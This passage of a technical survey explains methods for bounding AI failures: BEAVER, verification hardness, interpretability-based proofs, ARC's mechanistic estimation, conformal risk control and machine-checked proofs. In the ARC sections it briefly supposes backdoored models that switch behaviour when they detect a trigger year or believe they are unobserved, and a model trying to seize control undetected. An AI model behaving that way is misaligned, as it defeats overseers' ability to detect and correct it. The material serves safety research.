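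The method gives no upper limit on harm, so it cannot certify a prompt as safe. Wadhwa and colleagues ran their own implementation of it on 50 coding and 50 toxicity prompts for each of two models. Their implementation certified 51 of the 200 cases as risky, and BEAVER certified 92.

### Long answers

A cap of 32 tokens is short for most uses of a language model. BEAVER treats an answer that reaches the cap as finished, so its bounds don't cover anything the model would have written afterwards. Raising the cap soon makes the search infeasible, because the probability is spread over more and more answers. Suppose every token in an answer has probability 0.9, which is high for ordinary prose. The answer then has a probability of 3.4% if it is 32 tokens long, about one in 38,000 at 100 tokens, and 1.3 × 10⁻²³ at 500. If no 500-token answer is more probable than that, a search would have to find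 about 7 × 10²² passing answers to certify a prompt as safe.

A smaller tolerance ε leaves fewer prompts undecided, but requires many more forward passes. For Qwen3-4B on code, reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowered the number of undecided prompts from 176 to 99 out of 300, while the forward passes per prompt rose from 219 to 6,126.

Changing how the model picks its tokens helps more. The main experiments use the raw probabilities, but a company can have the model favour probable tokens and never pick improbable ones. With one typical combination of settings, the number of undecided coding prompts for Qwen3-4B fell from 144 to 9, and the number certified safe rose from 53 to 189. The company could rely on these results for its own service, but they would not apply to a customer who downloads the weights and uses other settings.

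Another option is to sample the long part of an output and bound only the short part. Wadhwa and colleagues did this with two reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They drew 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task, then bounded the probability that the answer following each chain passes. The bounds are strict for a given chain, but any conclusion about the prompt is statistical because the chains are a sample.

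For toxic text, 404 chains ended in a decision to refuse. BEAVER certified the answer that followed as safe in 46 cases and risky in 15, and left the other 343 undecided. A refusal can be worded in many ways, each with little probability. For code, when the draft in the chain passed the checker, BEAVER still certified the answer as risky 22% of the time for one model and 49% for the other. In the cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft stopped before the line where the insecure code would go.

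### Dependence on the checker

As in a held-out test, the result can only be as good as the checker, and a longer search won't correct the checker's mistakes. In earlier experiments, Wadhwa and colleagues raised the toxicity score at which an answer fails from 0.4 to 0.8, and the number of prompts certified risky for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 243 to 201, out of 318.

The email checker shows how a precise rule can differ from the intended objective. The developers want to know whether the model reveals private data it memorised in training. But the checker fails any address on the list, even if the model constructed it from the person's name and the pattern of the five examples. It also passes a private address that isn't on the list.

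### From one prompt to many prompts

A developer will want to know about more than one prompt. Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts per task at random from a larger collection, which combines ordinary requests with adversarial contexts (instructions placed before the request to provoke a failure). BEAVER gives a strict verdict on each sampled prompt. The number of risky verdicts follows a binomial distribution, so a Clopper–Pearson interval bounds the share of risky prompts in the whole collection. Undecided prompts count as not risky, which keeps the lower limit valid. This guarantee is statistical again because the prompts are chosen at random.

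With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the email collection are risky for each of the five models. In their introduction, Wadhwa and colleagues give this figure for all three tasks, but their results show lower minimums of 27% for code and 14% for toxic text. If BEAVER had certified all 300 prompts as safe, the rule of three would put the share of unsafe prompts at no more than 1%. BEAVER certified at most 151 in any task, which shows only that at least 44.5% of that collection is safe.

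These limits apply to the collection, not to adversarial prompts in general. The email collection contains 10,000 prompts, but a program generated them from 50 requests and variations on a single set of adversarial instructions. For claims about other requests, the sample size is closer to 50 than to 300.

### Why nobody can check every prompt

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) states a lower bound on the work needed for a strict guarantee over all prompts. The bound applies to any sound verifier that treats the model as a black box, meaning that it can only submit prompts and see the results. In the worst case, the number of queries has to grow in proportion to the number of possible prompts. The paper gives no proof, but the reason is that a verifier that skips one prompt can't distinguish the model from another that behaves identically everywhere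 else and fails on that prompt. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10⁵¹ prompts of ten tokens.

Knowing the weights doesn't remove the difficulty in general. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study whether any input makes a text-classifying transformer give a particular output. They prove that no algorithm can always decide this for an idealised class of transformers with unlimited numerical precision. Limiting the input's length makes the question decidable, but still NP-complete or harder. If the network calculates with a fixed number of bits, an algorithm exists, but its running time must grow exponentially in the worst case.

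*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves a similar result for simplified transformers in which each attention step looks at only one earlier or later position. The memory needed to decide whether such a network accepts at least one input can grow exponentially with the network's size. These worst-case results don't show that every trained network is this hard to check, and verifiers already handle some image classifiers and flight controllers.

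### Replacing the model with an automaton

Agarwal and colleagues propose translating the transformer into a weighted automaton, a much simpler model that is easier to analyse. A weighted automaton with r states has an r × r matrix M for each token, a starting vector α and a final vector β. It assigns to the text w₁w₂…w_n the value

$$f(w)=\alpha^{\top}M_{w_1}M_{w_2}\cdots M_{w_n}\,\beta$$

If these values are probabilities, standard linear algebra can determine how likely the automaton is to write a forbidden phrase anywhere in a text of any length, without listing the answers one by one.

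The matrices come from a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the transformer's output for that beginning followed by that ending. By a theorem from 1961, an automaton with r states can reproduce the function exactly if the table has rank r, meaning that every row is a linear combination of the same r rows. If the rank is higher, the closest table of rank r gives an automaton that approximates the function.

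The table is far too large for a real language model. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens each, it has over 5 × 10²⁰ entries. Allowing one more token in both multiplies this by about 2 × 10¹⁰. The construction also covers only one attention layer, while language models have dozens. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge the exponential growth and have not tried the method on a real transformer.

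They also describe a statistical test for models whose weights are secret. The tester samples texts from the model and checks whether their distribution is within ε of a given automaton's, measured by the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Their theorem requires the test to accept every distance below ε and reject every distance above it, which no finite sample can do reliably near the boundary. A workable version would need two thresholds and allow either result between them. A correct acceptance at ε = 0.01 would mean only that the model's failure rate is at most half a percentage point above the automaton's, so bounding rare failures would require a much smaller ε and far more samples.

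A more efficient way to calculate the matrices might not be enough, because the automaton can be enormous. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that a transformer whose size grows only polynomially with a number N can count up to 2 to the power 2^N. For N = 10, that is about 10³⁰⁸. An ordinary finite automaton, which has no weights, needs a doubly exponential number of states to do the same. This result concerns exact copies, so a small weighted automaton might still approximate a trained model well on the texts the model usually writes. However, the dangerous answers may be among those the model seldom writes.

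## Guarantees from understanding how a network computes

Trying every input can prove something about a network, but it soon takes too long. Understanding how the network arrives at its answers sometimes makes it possible to cover thousands of inputs in one step. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the algorithms inside trained networks. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used it in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* to prove how accurate some very small transformers are.

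The experiment used 151 transformers, each trained from a different random seed to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each network has one layer with a single attention head, the component that sets how much each number in the sequence contributes to the output. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of all sequences.

There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, sequences, so a computer can run a network on all of them. Doing so proves the network's exact accuracy, so no other proof can give a tighter bound. It is also the longest of the proofs compared, at about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, because it uses no knowledge of how the network computes. Every extra number in the sequence would multiply the work by at least 64.

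### Proofs that use the mechanism

Gross and colleagues found a simple algorithm in the weights. The head's attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1, and the head copies the numbers it attends to into the output. In the sequence 20, 7, 50, 31, the number 31 gets less than a billionth of the attention that 50 gets, so the network returns 50.

A shorter proof needs only part of this knowledge. Take one wrong answer, say 31. Each number in the sequence adds a term t to a total, and the network prefers 50 to 31 exactly if the total is negative. Let A be the sum of the terms for 50 and for the last number, 31. Suppose the network is right on the sequences 20, 20, 50, 31 and 7, 7, 50, 31. Then

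$$A+2t(20)<0\quad\text{and}\quad A+2t(7)<0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad A+t(20)+t(7)<0$$

The network must therefore also be right on 20, 7, 50, 31, so nobody has to run it on that sequence. The proof only has to check sequences made up of the largest number, the last number and one other. There are about 87,000 combinations of these three, not counting variations in how often each occurs. The order of the numbers slightly affects the network, so the proof assumes the worst order.

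This proof takes about four million times fewer operations, but it guarantees only 95.3% accuracy. If the proof cannot show that the network is right on the input 20, 20, 50, 31, it also leaves the input 20, 7, 50, 31 unproven, even if the network gets that one right.

A still shorter proof can't list all combinations of three numbers. Like interval arithmetic, it assumes the worst case for each part of the network separately, even if those worst cases can't occur together. Suppose one part contributes −10y and another contributes 10y + z, where y is 0 or 1 and z lies between −1 and 1. The sum is never below −1, but adding the separate minimums, −10 (at y = 1) and −1 (at y = 0), gives a bound of −11. If the proof first moves the 10y from the second part to the first, the two terms cancel and the bound becomes −1. This rearrangement raised the shorter proof's guaranteed accuracy from 34.9%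 to 70.2%.

| Proof strategy | What the proof goes through | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | All sequences | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Combinations of two numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

These are three of 102 strategies. Several others also simplify the attention scores or the path that bypasses the attention head, and they guarantee between 28% and 68%. They save no operations on networks this small, though some would on larger ones.

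All these guarantees are strict, and they cover accuracy over the whole input distribution, unlike a proof of local robustness around one image. The accuracies they guarantee are unimpressive compared with what ordinary testing can support, which is about 98.7% with 95% confidence from 10,000 random sequences. The proofs are more informative as a check on the explanation behind them. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a researcher turns an explanation into a program that computes a worst-case bound, and a good explanation should give a tight bound with little computation. Gross and colleagues found some evidence for this. Among proofs of about the same length, the bound was tighter for networks that fitted the assumed attention rule more closely.

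### Small errors with no known structure

The attention scores form a table with a row and a column for each of the 64 numbers. The scores depend almost entirely on the size of the number that the head attends to. Calculating the whole table takes several matrix multiplications, so Gross and colleagues also tried simplifying each matrix before multiplying. Each simplification introduced a small error. They did not know how these errors combine, so they had to assume the worst combination in the proof. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound trivial.

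The problem gets worse in larger networks. Suppose a neuron adds up 10,000 values, each with an error of 0.001 that could be positive or negative. The total error is about 0.1 if the signs are random, because the errors mostly cancel, but 10 if the signs are all the same. A strict proof must allow for 10 unless it shows that the errors cancel. If the same factor of 100 arose in each of three layers, the bound would be a million times too loose. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases there is no short, human-readable reason why such errors cancel. If so, a better understanding of the network would not shorten the proof.

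Sometimes there is a reason. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. These networks contain a layer of ordinary neurons, which the transformers of Gross and colleagues lacked. The paper arranges the neurons in an order ξ such that neighbours respond almost alike to every input a. The layer's output is then close to an integral:

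$$\sum_i w_i\,f(a;\xi_i)\;\approx\; Z\int f(a;\xi)\,d\xi$$

Here w_i is the weight of neuron i, f is its response and Z is a constant. Each neuron supplies the area of one narrow box under a curve, and the exact area under the curve (the integral) has a known formula. The error of each box is at most its width times the amount the curve can vary inside it. With 100 equal boxes on an interval of length 1 and a slope of at most 1, the total error is at most 0.01. This limit holds for every input. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) also gives compact proofs for networks that learn group operations, which include clock addition.

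### Estimates that presume independence

Where no such structure is known, Gross and colleagues suggest calculating what would typically happen instead of the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has been developing estimates of this kind since at least 2022. A mechanistic estimate, which ARC used to call a heuristic argument, derives a network's average behaviour from its weights rather than from sample runs. It treats quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise.

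ARC is mainly interested in rare failures. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) defined the task as estimating the probability that a model's output has some formally defined property when the inputs come from a known distribution. They studied how often a random input makes a given token the model's top choice. Parulekar and Liu later compared sampling-based methods on the same task. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) explained why even very small probabilities matter. A model might behave normally until it detects that the year is 2032, and a failure that is very rare in testing would then become common.

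Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how knowing a program's structure could make it easier to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose a program flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while testing for the catastrophe directly would take 10¹⁸.

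If the three conditions in this example always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate. A mechanistic estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound.

### Cumulant propagation on one layer

ARC's main method, cumulant propagation, passes a summary of a probability distribution through the network, layer by layer. The summary consists of cumulants, which are numbers that describe the distribution. The first cumulants are the means, and the second are the variances and covariances. Third and higher cumulants are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure departures from one.

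Take a network with two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The first layer computes z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and applies ReLU to both, which gives h₁ and h₂. The output is ReLU(h₁ − h₂). The simplest useful version of the method tracks means, variances and covariances:

1. It passes them through the weighted sums, which is exact. Both z₁ and z₂ have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6.
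2. It treats z₁ and z₂ as normally distributed and works out the effect of ReLU. Simple integrals give h₁ and h₂ a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. For the covariance, it multiplies the old value by the average slope of ReLU at each neuron, which is ½. The result is 0.6 × ½ × ½ = 0.15. (The exact value is 0.18.)
3. It repeats both steps for the next layer. The difference h₁ − h₂ has mean 0 and an estimated variance of 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.382. If it were normally distributed, the average output would be 0.399 × √0.382, or 0.247.

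The true average is 0.178, so the estimate is almost 40% too high. The main reason is that h₁ − h₂ is far from normal. It is exactly 0 whenever z₁ and z₂ are both negative, which happens 35% of the time. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up hundreds of weakly related values, so the sum is close to normal. Tracking third and fourth cumulants corrects much of the remaining difference, but takes more computation.

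### A speed-up for wide random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, worked out which cumulants to track and how to store them. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a plain network in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. The paper studies MLPs with n neurons per layer, random weights and normally distributed inputs. Ignoring constant factors, sampling needs 1/ε² runs of n² operations each to estimate the average output with a mean squared error of ε². The best version of cumulant propagation needs n/ε² operations in total, a factor of n fewer. The theorem holds for a fixed number of layers, as the width grows, and for small enough ε. It also assumes that the neurons apply polynomials instead of ReLU, though the experiments used ReLU.

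Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, in networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with fewer than 1/100 as many operations. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a factor of 1,000. With eight, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the method's error grows with a power of the depth, while the error of sampling doesn't depend on depth. The method also often took longer to run than sampling, because its code is not yet optimised.

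To study rare events, they replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether the value exceeds 3, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. They set a budget of about as many operations as 5,695 sample runs would take. With that budget, sampling estimates probabilities below one in 5,695 less accurately than always guessing zero. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30% for some probabilities 100 times lower than that, around two in a million. It beat every other method they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,695.

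These results prove nothing about any one trained network, because the theorem limits only the average squared error over random weights. By Markov's inequality, at most 1% of random networks can have a squared error over 100 times that average, but the theorem doesn't identify them. Training moves the weights away from the random distribution, so even the 1% limit no longer applies. In trained networks, higher cumulants that the method ignores can become important. The method also needs a formula for the input distribution. Customers' questions to the pharmacy have no such formula, and Wu and colleagues list inputs known only from examples as another open problem.

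They eventually want to train networks on such estimates, so that a model could learn to avoid a rare disaster that never occurred in training. In a first attempt, they trained a network with layers of 8 neurons to imitate one with layers of 16. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that something similar is possible for every network, provided the estimator gets help. Let M be a network with parameters θ that takes a context c and a random input x. The matching sampling principle says that for every architecture there is an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π about as long as θ or shorter, such that

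$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x\,M_\theta(c,x)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the squared error of an average over 1/ε² samples, and G is allowed about as much time as it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. G must also be mechanistic, though ARC has no formal definition of that term. The context is included so that π can't simply state the answer.

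The conjecture rests on the idea that a result too unusual to be chance must have a cause, and that π can identify it. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, but a rough calculation predicts 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If only ten of the bits affect the output, an estimator given their positions can try all 1,024 combinations of those bits and compute the exact percentage.

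The explanation doesn't have to make sense to a person, and it may be as large as the network. It also has to be found, and in another version of the principle, a second algorithm with access to the training process builds π during training, in about the time training takes. This access may be essential, because the theorems on undetectable backdoors imply that no efficient method can find every hidden behaviour from the finished weights alone.

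Even a proof of the principle would limit only the average error over contexts, or over contexts and training runs. G also doesn't have to check that π is true. ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do much better on trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit. That improvement would matter for rare failures, but the principle doesn't guarantee it.

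### A trained network with 432 parameters

*AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters for testing such methods. ARC has done the most work on the networks that take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

The smallest of these networks has 10 parameters and takes two numbers as input. ARC showed from the weights that it can make errors only where its output depends on a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with a₀ and a₁ equal to within about one part in 2,048. If they were exactly equal, the network would make no errors. The slight difference produces an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to find this error rate. For a network with 32 parameters and three inputs, ARC's estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling.

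The next network has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do. One of them tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Most of the other neurons are more densely connected, and the approximation errors grow as the analysis continues. Testing the network on 450 random sequences estimates its accuracy to within about one percentage point and takes almost no compute. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to do as well as this sampling by analysing the network's weights. Qwen3.5-4B, the language model in the compression bound, has about nine million times as many parameters.

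No solution has been confirmed since. In a 2026 discussion of *Returning to ARC*, a commenter claimed to have calculated the accuracy of the 432-parameter network from its weights, but the evidence is in a private repository. The commenter says the calculation agrees with a sampling estimate to six decimal places, with a difference of exactly zero. An independent calculation would hardly ever agree that closely with a random sample unless the sample contained tens of billions of sequences. The two figures may therefore come from the same sample, in which case the match would be little evidence that the method works.

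In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges that its methods break down as depth grows, even for random networks. It invites improvements through a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes. The current round uses random networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, and entries close on 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. Contestants may use any method, though ARC expects the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

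Some entries suggest that running the network is still useful at these depths. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, used a fixed set of evenly spread inputs that doesn't depend on the network, and got a squared error 2.7 times lower than the random-sampling reference. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an entry for the current round that weights a form of covariance propagation at 75% and sampling at 25%. Both reports come from the contestants themselves and use public test networks, so the final ranking may differ.

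### Christiano's bet and the doubts about it

Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, argues for the programme in *Returning to ARC*. He gives a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup. If developers knew why a model gives good answers in training, they could predict when it would stop giving them. For example, the model might tell the truth only when it believes it is in training.

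The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. Christiano thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising result of this kind. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity. Gradient descent finds the regularities in a neural network, so a similar search would have to find the explanations. He thinks this is less likely than not. He estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

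The success of mathematicians is weaker evidence for the second assumption than for the first, because mathematicians choose their problems and may spend decades on them. ARC's method has to explain whatever training produces, in about the time that training takes. Researchers have so far failed to explain the 432-parameter network, even though it took very little computation to train.

A commenter on Christiano's post objects that whether an action serves someone's intentions depends on the person, the situation and the consequences, and that the weights don't determine which of these matter. A complete account of the computation would therefore not settle whether a model is aligned. This is a fair objection to any claim that explanations alone are enough, but it applies less to ARC's narrower aim of estimating how often a model's output would trigger a given alarm, since someone else has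 to define the alarm.

Christiano accepts that the definition matters. In the same discussion, he suggests asking the estimator for the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. The estimate should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take control, unless the model could do so in a way that the investigation would miss. He therefore suggests asking about a more thorough investigation, with all AI systems shut down, but concedes that this would still be far from completely reliable.

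## Releasing only outputs that pass a check

A company that can't explain its network can still release to customers only the outputs that pass a check. Any guarantee then applies to the system as a whole, and it can hold even if the network is poor, because more of the outputs will fail the check and be withheld.

### Choosing a threshold

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant gives each answer a confidence score between 0 and 1. The pharmacy sends the answer if the score is at least λ, and otherwise a pharmacist takes over. The loss is 1 if a wrong answer from the assistant reaches the customer, and 0 otherwise. How high must λ be to keep the expected loss at or below a target α, such as 5%?

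Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule for this. It generalises conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the late 1990s. Conformal prediction replaces a model's single guess with a set of candidates that contains the right answer with a chosen probability. The more general rule needs n calibration cases, which have known answers and played no part in training. If L_i(λ) is the loss on case i and no loss can exceed B, the pharmacy takes the lowest λ for which

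$$\frac{L_1(\lambda)+L_2(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+B}{n+1}\;\le\;\alpha$$

With 999 calibration questions, B = 1 and α = 5%, the sum of the losses plus 1 must be at most 50, so the pharmacy raises λ until at most 49 of the 999 questions get a wrong answer.

To see why this works, add the next customer's question as case number 1,000, and suppose the pharmacy knew the right answer to it. It could then find the lowest threshold λ′ at which all 1,000 cases have at most 50 losses. Assume that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. (Independent draws from one distribution always are.) The new case is then equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its expected loss at λ′ is at most 50/1,000, or 5%. The pharmacy doesn't actually know the right answer, but one case can add at most one loss. A threshold with 49 losses on the first 999 cases therefore has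 at most 50 on all 1,000, so it can't be lower than λ′. Raising the threshold never increases a loss, so the expected loss at the pharmacy's threshold is also at most 5%.

The proof assumes nothing about the model or its scores. Good scores only reduce how many answers the pharmacy must withhold. If the assistant is wrong on 30% of questions and its scores are random numbers, the pharmacy must withhold about 83% of all answers to reach the target. If every wrong answer scores lower than every right one, withholding 25% is enough.

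Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the rule on a network that marks polyps in images of the gut, with a target of missing 10% of a polyp's pixels on average. They calibrated on 1,000 images and tested on 781 others, repeating this over 1,000 random splits of the data. The average share of missed pixels was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points across splits.

That spread matters because the 5% in the pharmacy's guarantee is an average over calibration samples as well as over customers. The guarantee has no failure probability δ, but the pharmacy has only one calibration sample, and its true error rate may be above the target. With 999 cases, this happens for nearly half of all samples, and about one sample in 20 leads to a true rate above 6.2%. For 95% confidence that its own rate is at most 5%, the pharmacy would have to allow 38 losses instead of 49. (This follows from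 the same binomial calculation as the exact limits for held-out tests.)

The target is also a share of all questions, including those sent to the pharmacist. With a 5% target, if the pharmacy withholds 80% of the answers, up to a quarter of those it sends can be wrong. When errors have to be rare, the rule needs at least as many cases as testing does. For a target of one in a million, B/(n + 1) alone exceeds α unless there are at least 999,999 calibration cases, and with exactly that many, the threshold must not let any errors through.

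### Removing doubtful claims from an answer

A long answer may contain one false claim among ten true ones, and withholding the whole answer would waste the true ones. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove only the doubtful claims. They had GPT-4 answer a question, split the answer into claims, and answer the same question five more times. A claim's score is the number of those five answers that repeat it. The system deletes every claim that scores below the threshold and joins the rest into a new answer. The loss is 1 if any remaining claim is false.

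Mohri and Hashimoto hand-labelled GPT-4's answers to 50 inputs from each of three collections. For short biographies, only about 25% of the original answers contained no false claim. The filter raised this to about 80% but removed about half of the claims. One paragraph about a Romanian activist shrank to his dates of birth and death, his nationality, his region and the fact that he was a political activist. On the other two tasks, about 75% of the original answers contained no false claim. The filter raised that share by about 15 points on both, removing a quarter of the claims for questions from Google searches and a tenth for mathematics problems.

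On average over 1,000 random splits into calibration and test halves, the results closely matched the targets. But each half had only 25 inputs, and the share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across splits. A user with one such calibration sample could easily get 70% correct instead of 80%.

A weaker guarantee could limit the share of false claims in an answer. But removing a true claim increases that share, so a higher threshold can raise the loss, and the proof fails. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for losses like this, the expected loss under their rule can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, B. They restore the guarantee by replacing each loss with the largest loss at any equal or higher threshold, but this withholds a lot when the loss often rises with the threshold.

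If the filter deletes everything in an answer, the answer contains no false claims and counts as a success. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, therefore also measured how many answers still had any content, and whether that content was enough to answer the question. They gave the models reference texts and tested them on the same three kinds of task. At high targets, the filter kept few of the true claims with every scoring method they compared. Larger scoring models didn't reliably help. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did as well as the one with 32 billion. A specialised model with 184 million parameters, which judges whether a text supports a claim, matched or beat the language models as a scorer. The paper reports that this model used over 100 times less computation, although the paper's own table implies about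 30 times less per call than gpt-oss-20b.

Chen and colleagues then deliberately broke the exchangeability assumption by setting the threshold with Mohri and Hashimoto's GPT-4 claims and applying it to claims from a different model. The share of answers free of false claims fell below the target, most of all in mathematics. They also tried replacing 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones, and this share dropped sharply. Calibrating on data with enough such false claims brought it back to the target, but far more answers were left empty. To calibrate this way, a company would also need to know in advance how many such claims to expect.

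### An average can hide a bad group

Like any limit on an average loss, the 5% target allows errors to cluster in one group of questions, such as those about medicines for children. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) addresses this by enforcing the guarantee separately for each group. The pharmacy could do the same by setting a separate threshold for questions about children, but each group would then need its own calibration cases. With 100 cases, the rule allows 4 errors. With fewer than 19, even zero errors would not satisfy the rule, so the pharmacy would have to withhold every answer in the group. Releasing answers about each of 1,000 medicines under a separate 5% guarantee would therefore take at least 19,000 labelled questions.

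Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over the questions in each group. A parent who asks about one child's dose learns only that the system rarely errs on questions of that type, and someone still has to check the answer to know that it is right.

### Proofs that a small program can check

For some tasks, the model can supply a proof with its answer. A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, is a program for writing proofs in a formal language that gives every statement one exact meaning. Its core is the kernel, a comparatively small program that contains a fixed list of inference rules, such as the rule that "B" follows from "A" and "A implies B". The kernel accepts a proof only if every step applies one of these rules to statements that are already established, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. Only an error in the kernel could let a wrong proof through,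 and errors are easier to rule out in a small program than in a large one.

Checking a proof is quick, but writing one used to take a lot of work. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, gives the example of seL4, the verified core of an operating system. Its 8,700 lines of code needed about 165,000 lines of proof. When its developers added one feature, verifying the system again took about a person-year.

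Donaldson describes the leading models of late 2025, in his case Claude Opus 4.5, as a step change in formal proof. He had never used Lean, but with AI he quickly completed a sizeable proof about which sets of data a random generator can produce. He also sees growing evidence that language models can repair proofs after code changes. This is one expert's experience, and he gives no success rates. The success rate matters less than usual for release decisions, because a failed attempt wastes only time and computing power. Donaldson is less hopeful about fully automatic verification algorithms. Their difficulty comes from the number of possible states, which a language model can't reduce.

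The kernel can't detect a mistake in the specification. Suppose a model writes a dose calculator for the pharmacy and proves that the calculated dose never exceeds the handbook's maximum for the patient's weight. If the specification takes weights in kilograms but the order form collects pounds, the proof is still valid, yet the program will treat a 20 kg child as if they weighed 44 kg. Donaldson therefore considers reviewing and testing specifications more important than ever now that AI writes the proofs.

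### Models trained to prove their answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, study models that learn to prove their answers to a verifier. In their work, a verifier is an efficient program, written by people, that may use random numbers and question the model over several rounds before it accepts or rejects an answer. Let F\*(x) be the right answer to question x. A verifier is sound with error s if

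$$P\big(V\text{ accepts }y\big)\le s\quad\text{for every question } x,\text{ every wrong answer } y\ne F^*(x)\text{ and every prover}$$

The prover is whoever tries to convince the verifier. It may have unlimited computing power and a copy of the verifier's code. A model's verifiability is β if

$$P_{x\sim\mu}\big(V\text{ accepts the model's own answer to }x\big)=\beta$$

where μ is the distribution of questions. Soundness is a property of the verifier alone, so a person can prove it before anyone trains a model. Verifiability depends on how well training worked, and it is only an average over μ. The pharmacy could estimate it with an ordinary held-out test, and wouldn't need labelled answers because the verifier does the grading. Since the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, the model must be right on at least β − s of the questions. With β = 90% and s = 0.1%, that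 is 89.9%.

In their experiment, Amit and colleagues trained a transformer to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove that it was correct. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6. A suitable proof is a pair of whole numbers, here −1 and 3, such that

$$(-1)\cdot 84+3\cdot 30=6$$

The verifier checks this equation and that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. If the model output 12 instead, the verifier would reject it because 12 doesn't divide 30. If the model output 3, no pair of whole numbers could satisfy the equation, because every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6. The soundness error is zero no matter how badly the model has learned arithmetic.

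A change in the questions therefore does much less damage here than with a calibrated threshold. If the pharmacy's questions change, its threshold may let more wrong answers through, whereas a sound verifier would reject more answers, and the customer would wait longer or get none. When s is above zero, a user who keeps asking for new answers until the verifier accepts one is more likely to end up with a wrong answer, because each wrong attempt may be accepted. With s = 0.1%, a hundred attempts can raise the probability of accepting a wrong answer to almost 10%. Running the verifier twice on each answer with fresh random numbers, and requiring it to accept both times, reduces s to one in a million.

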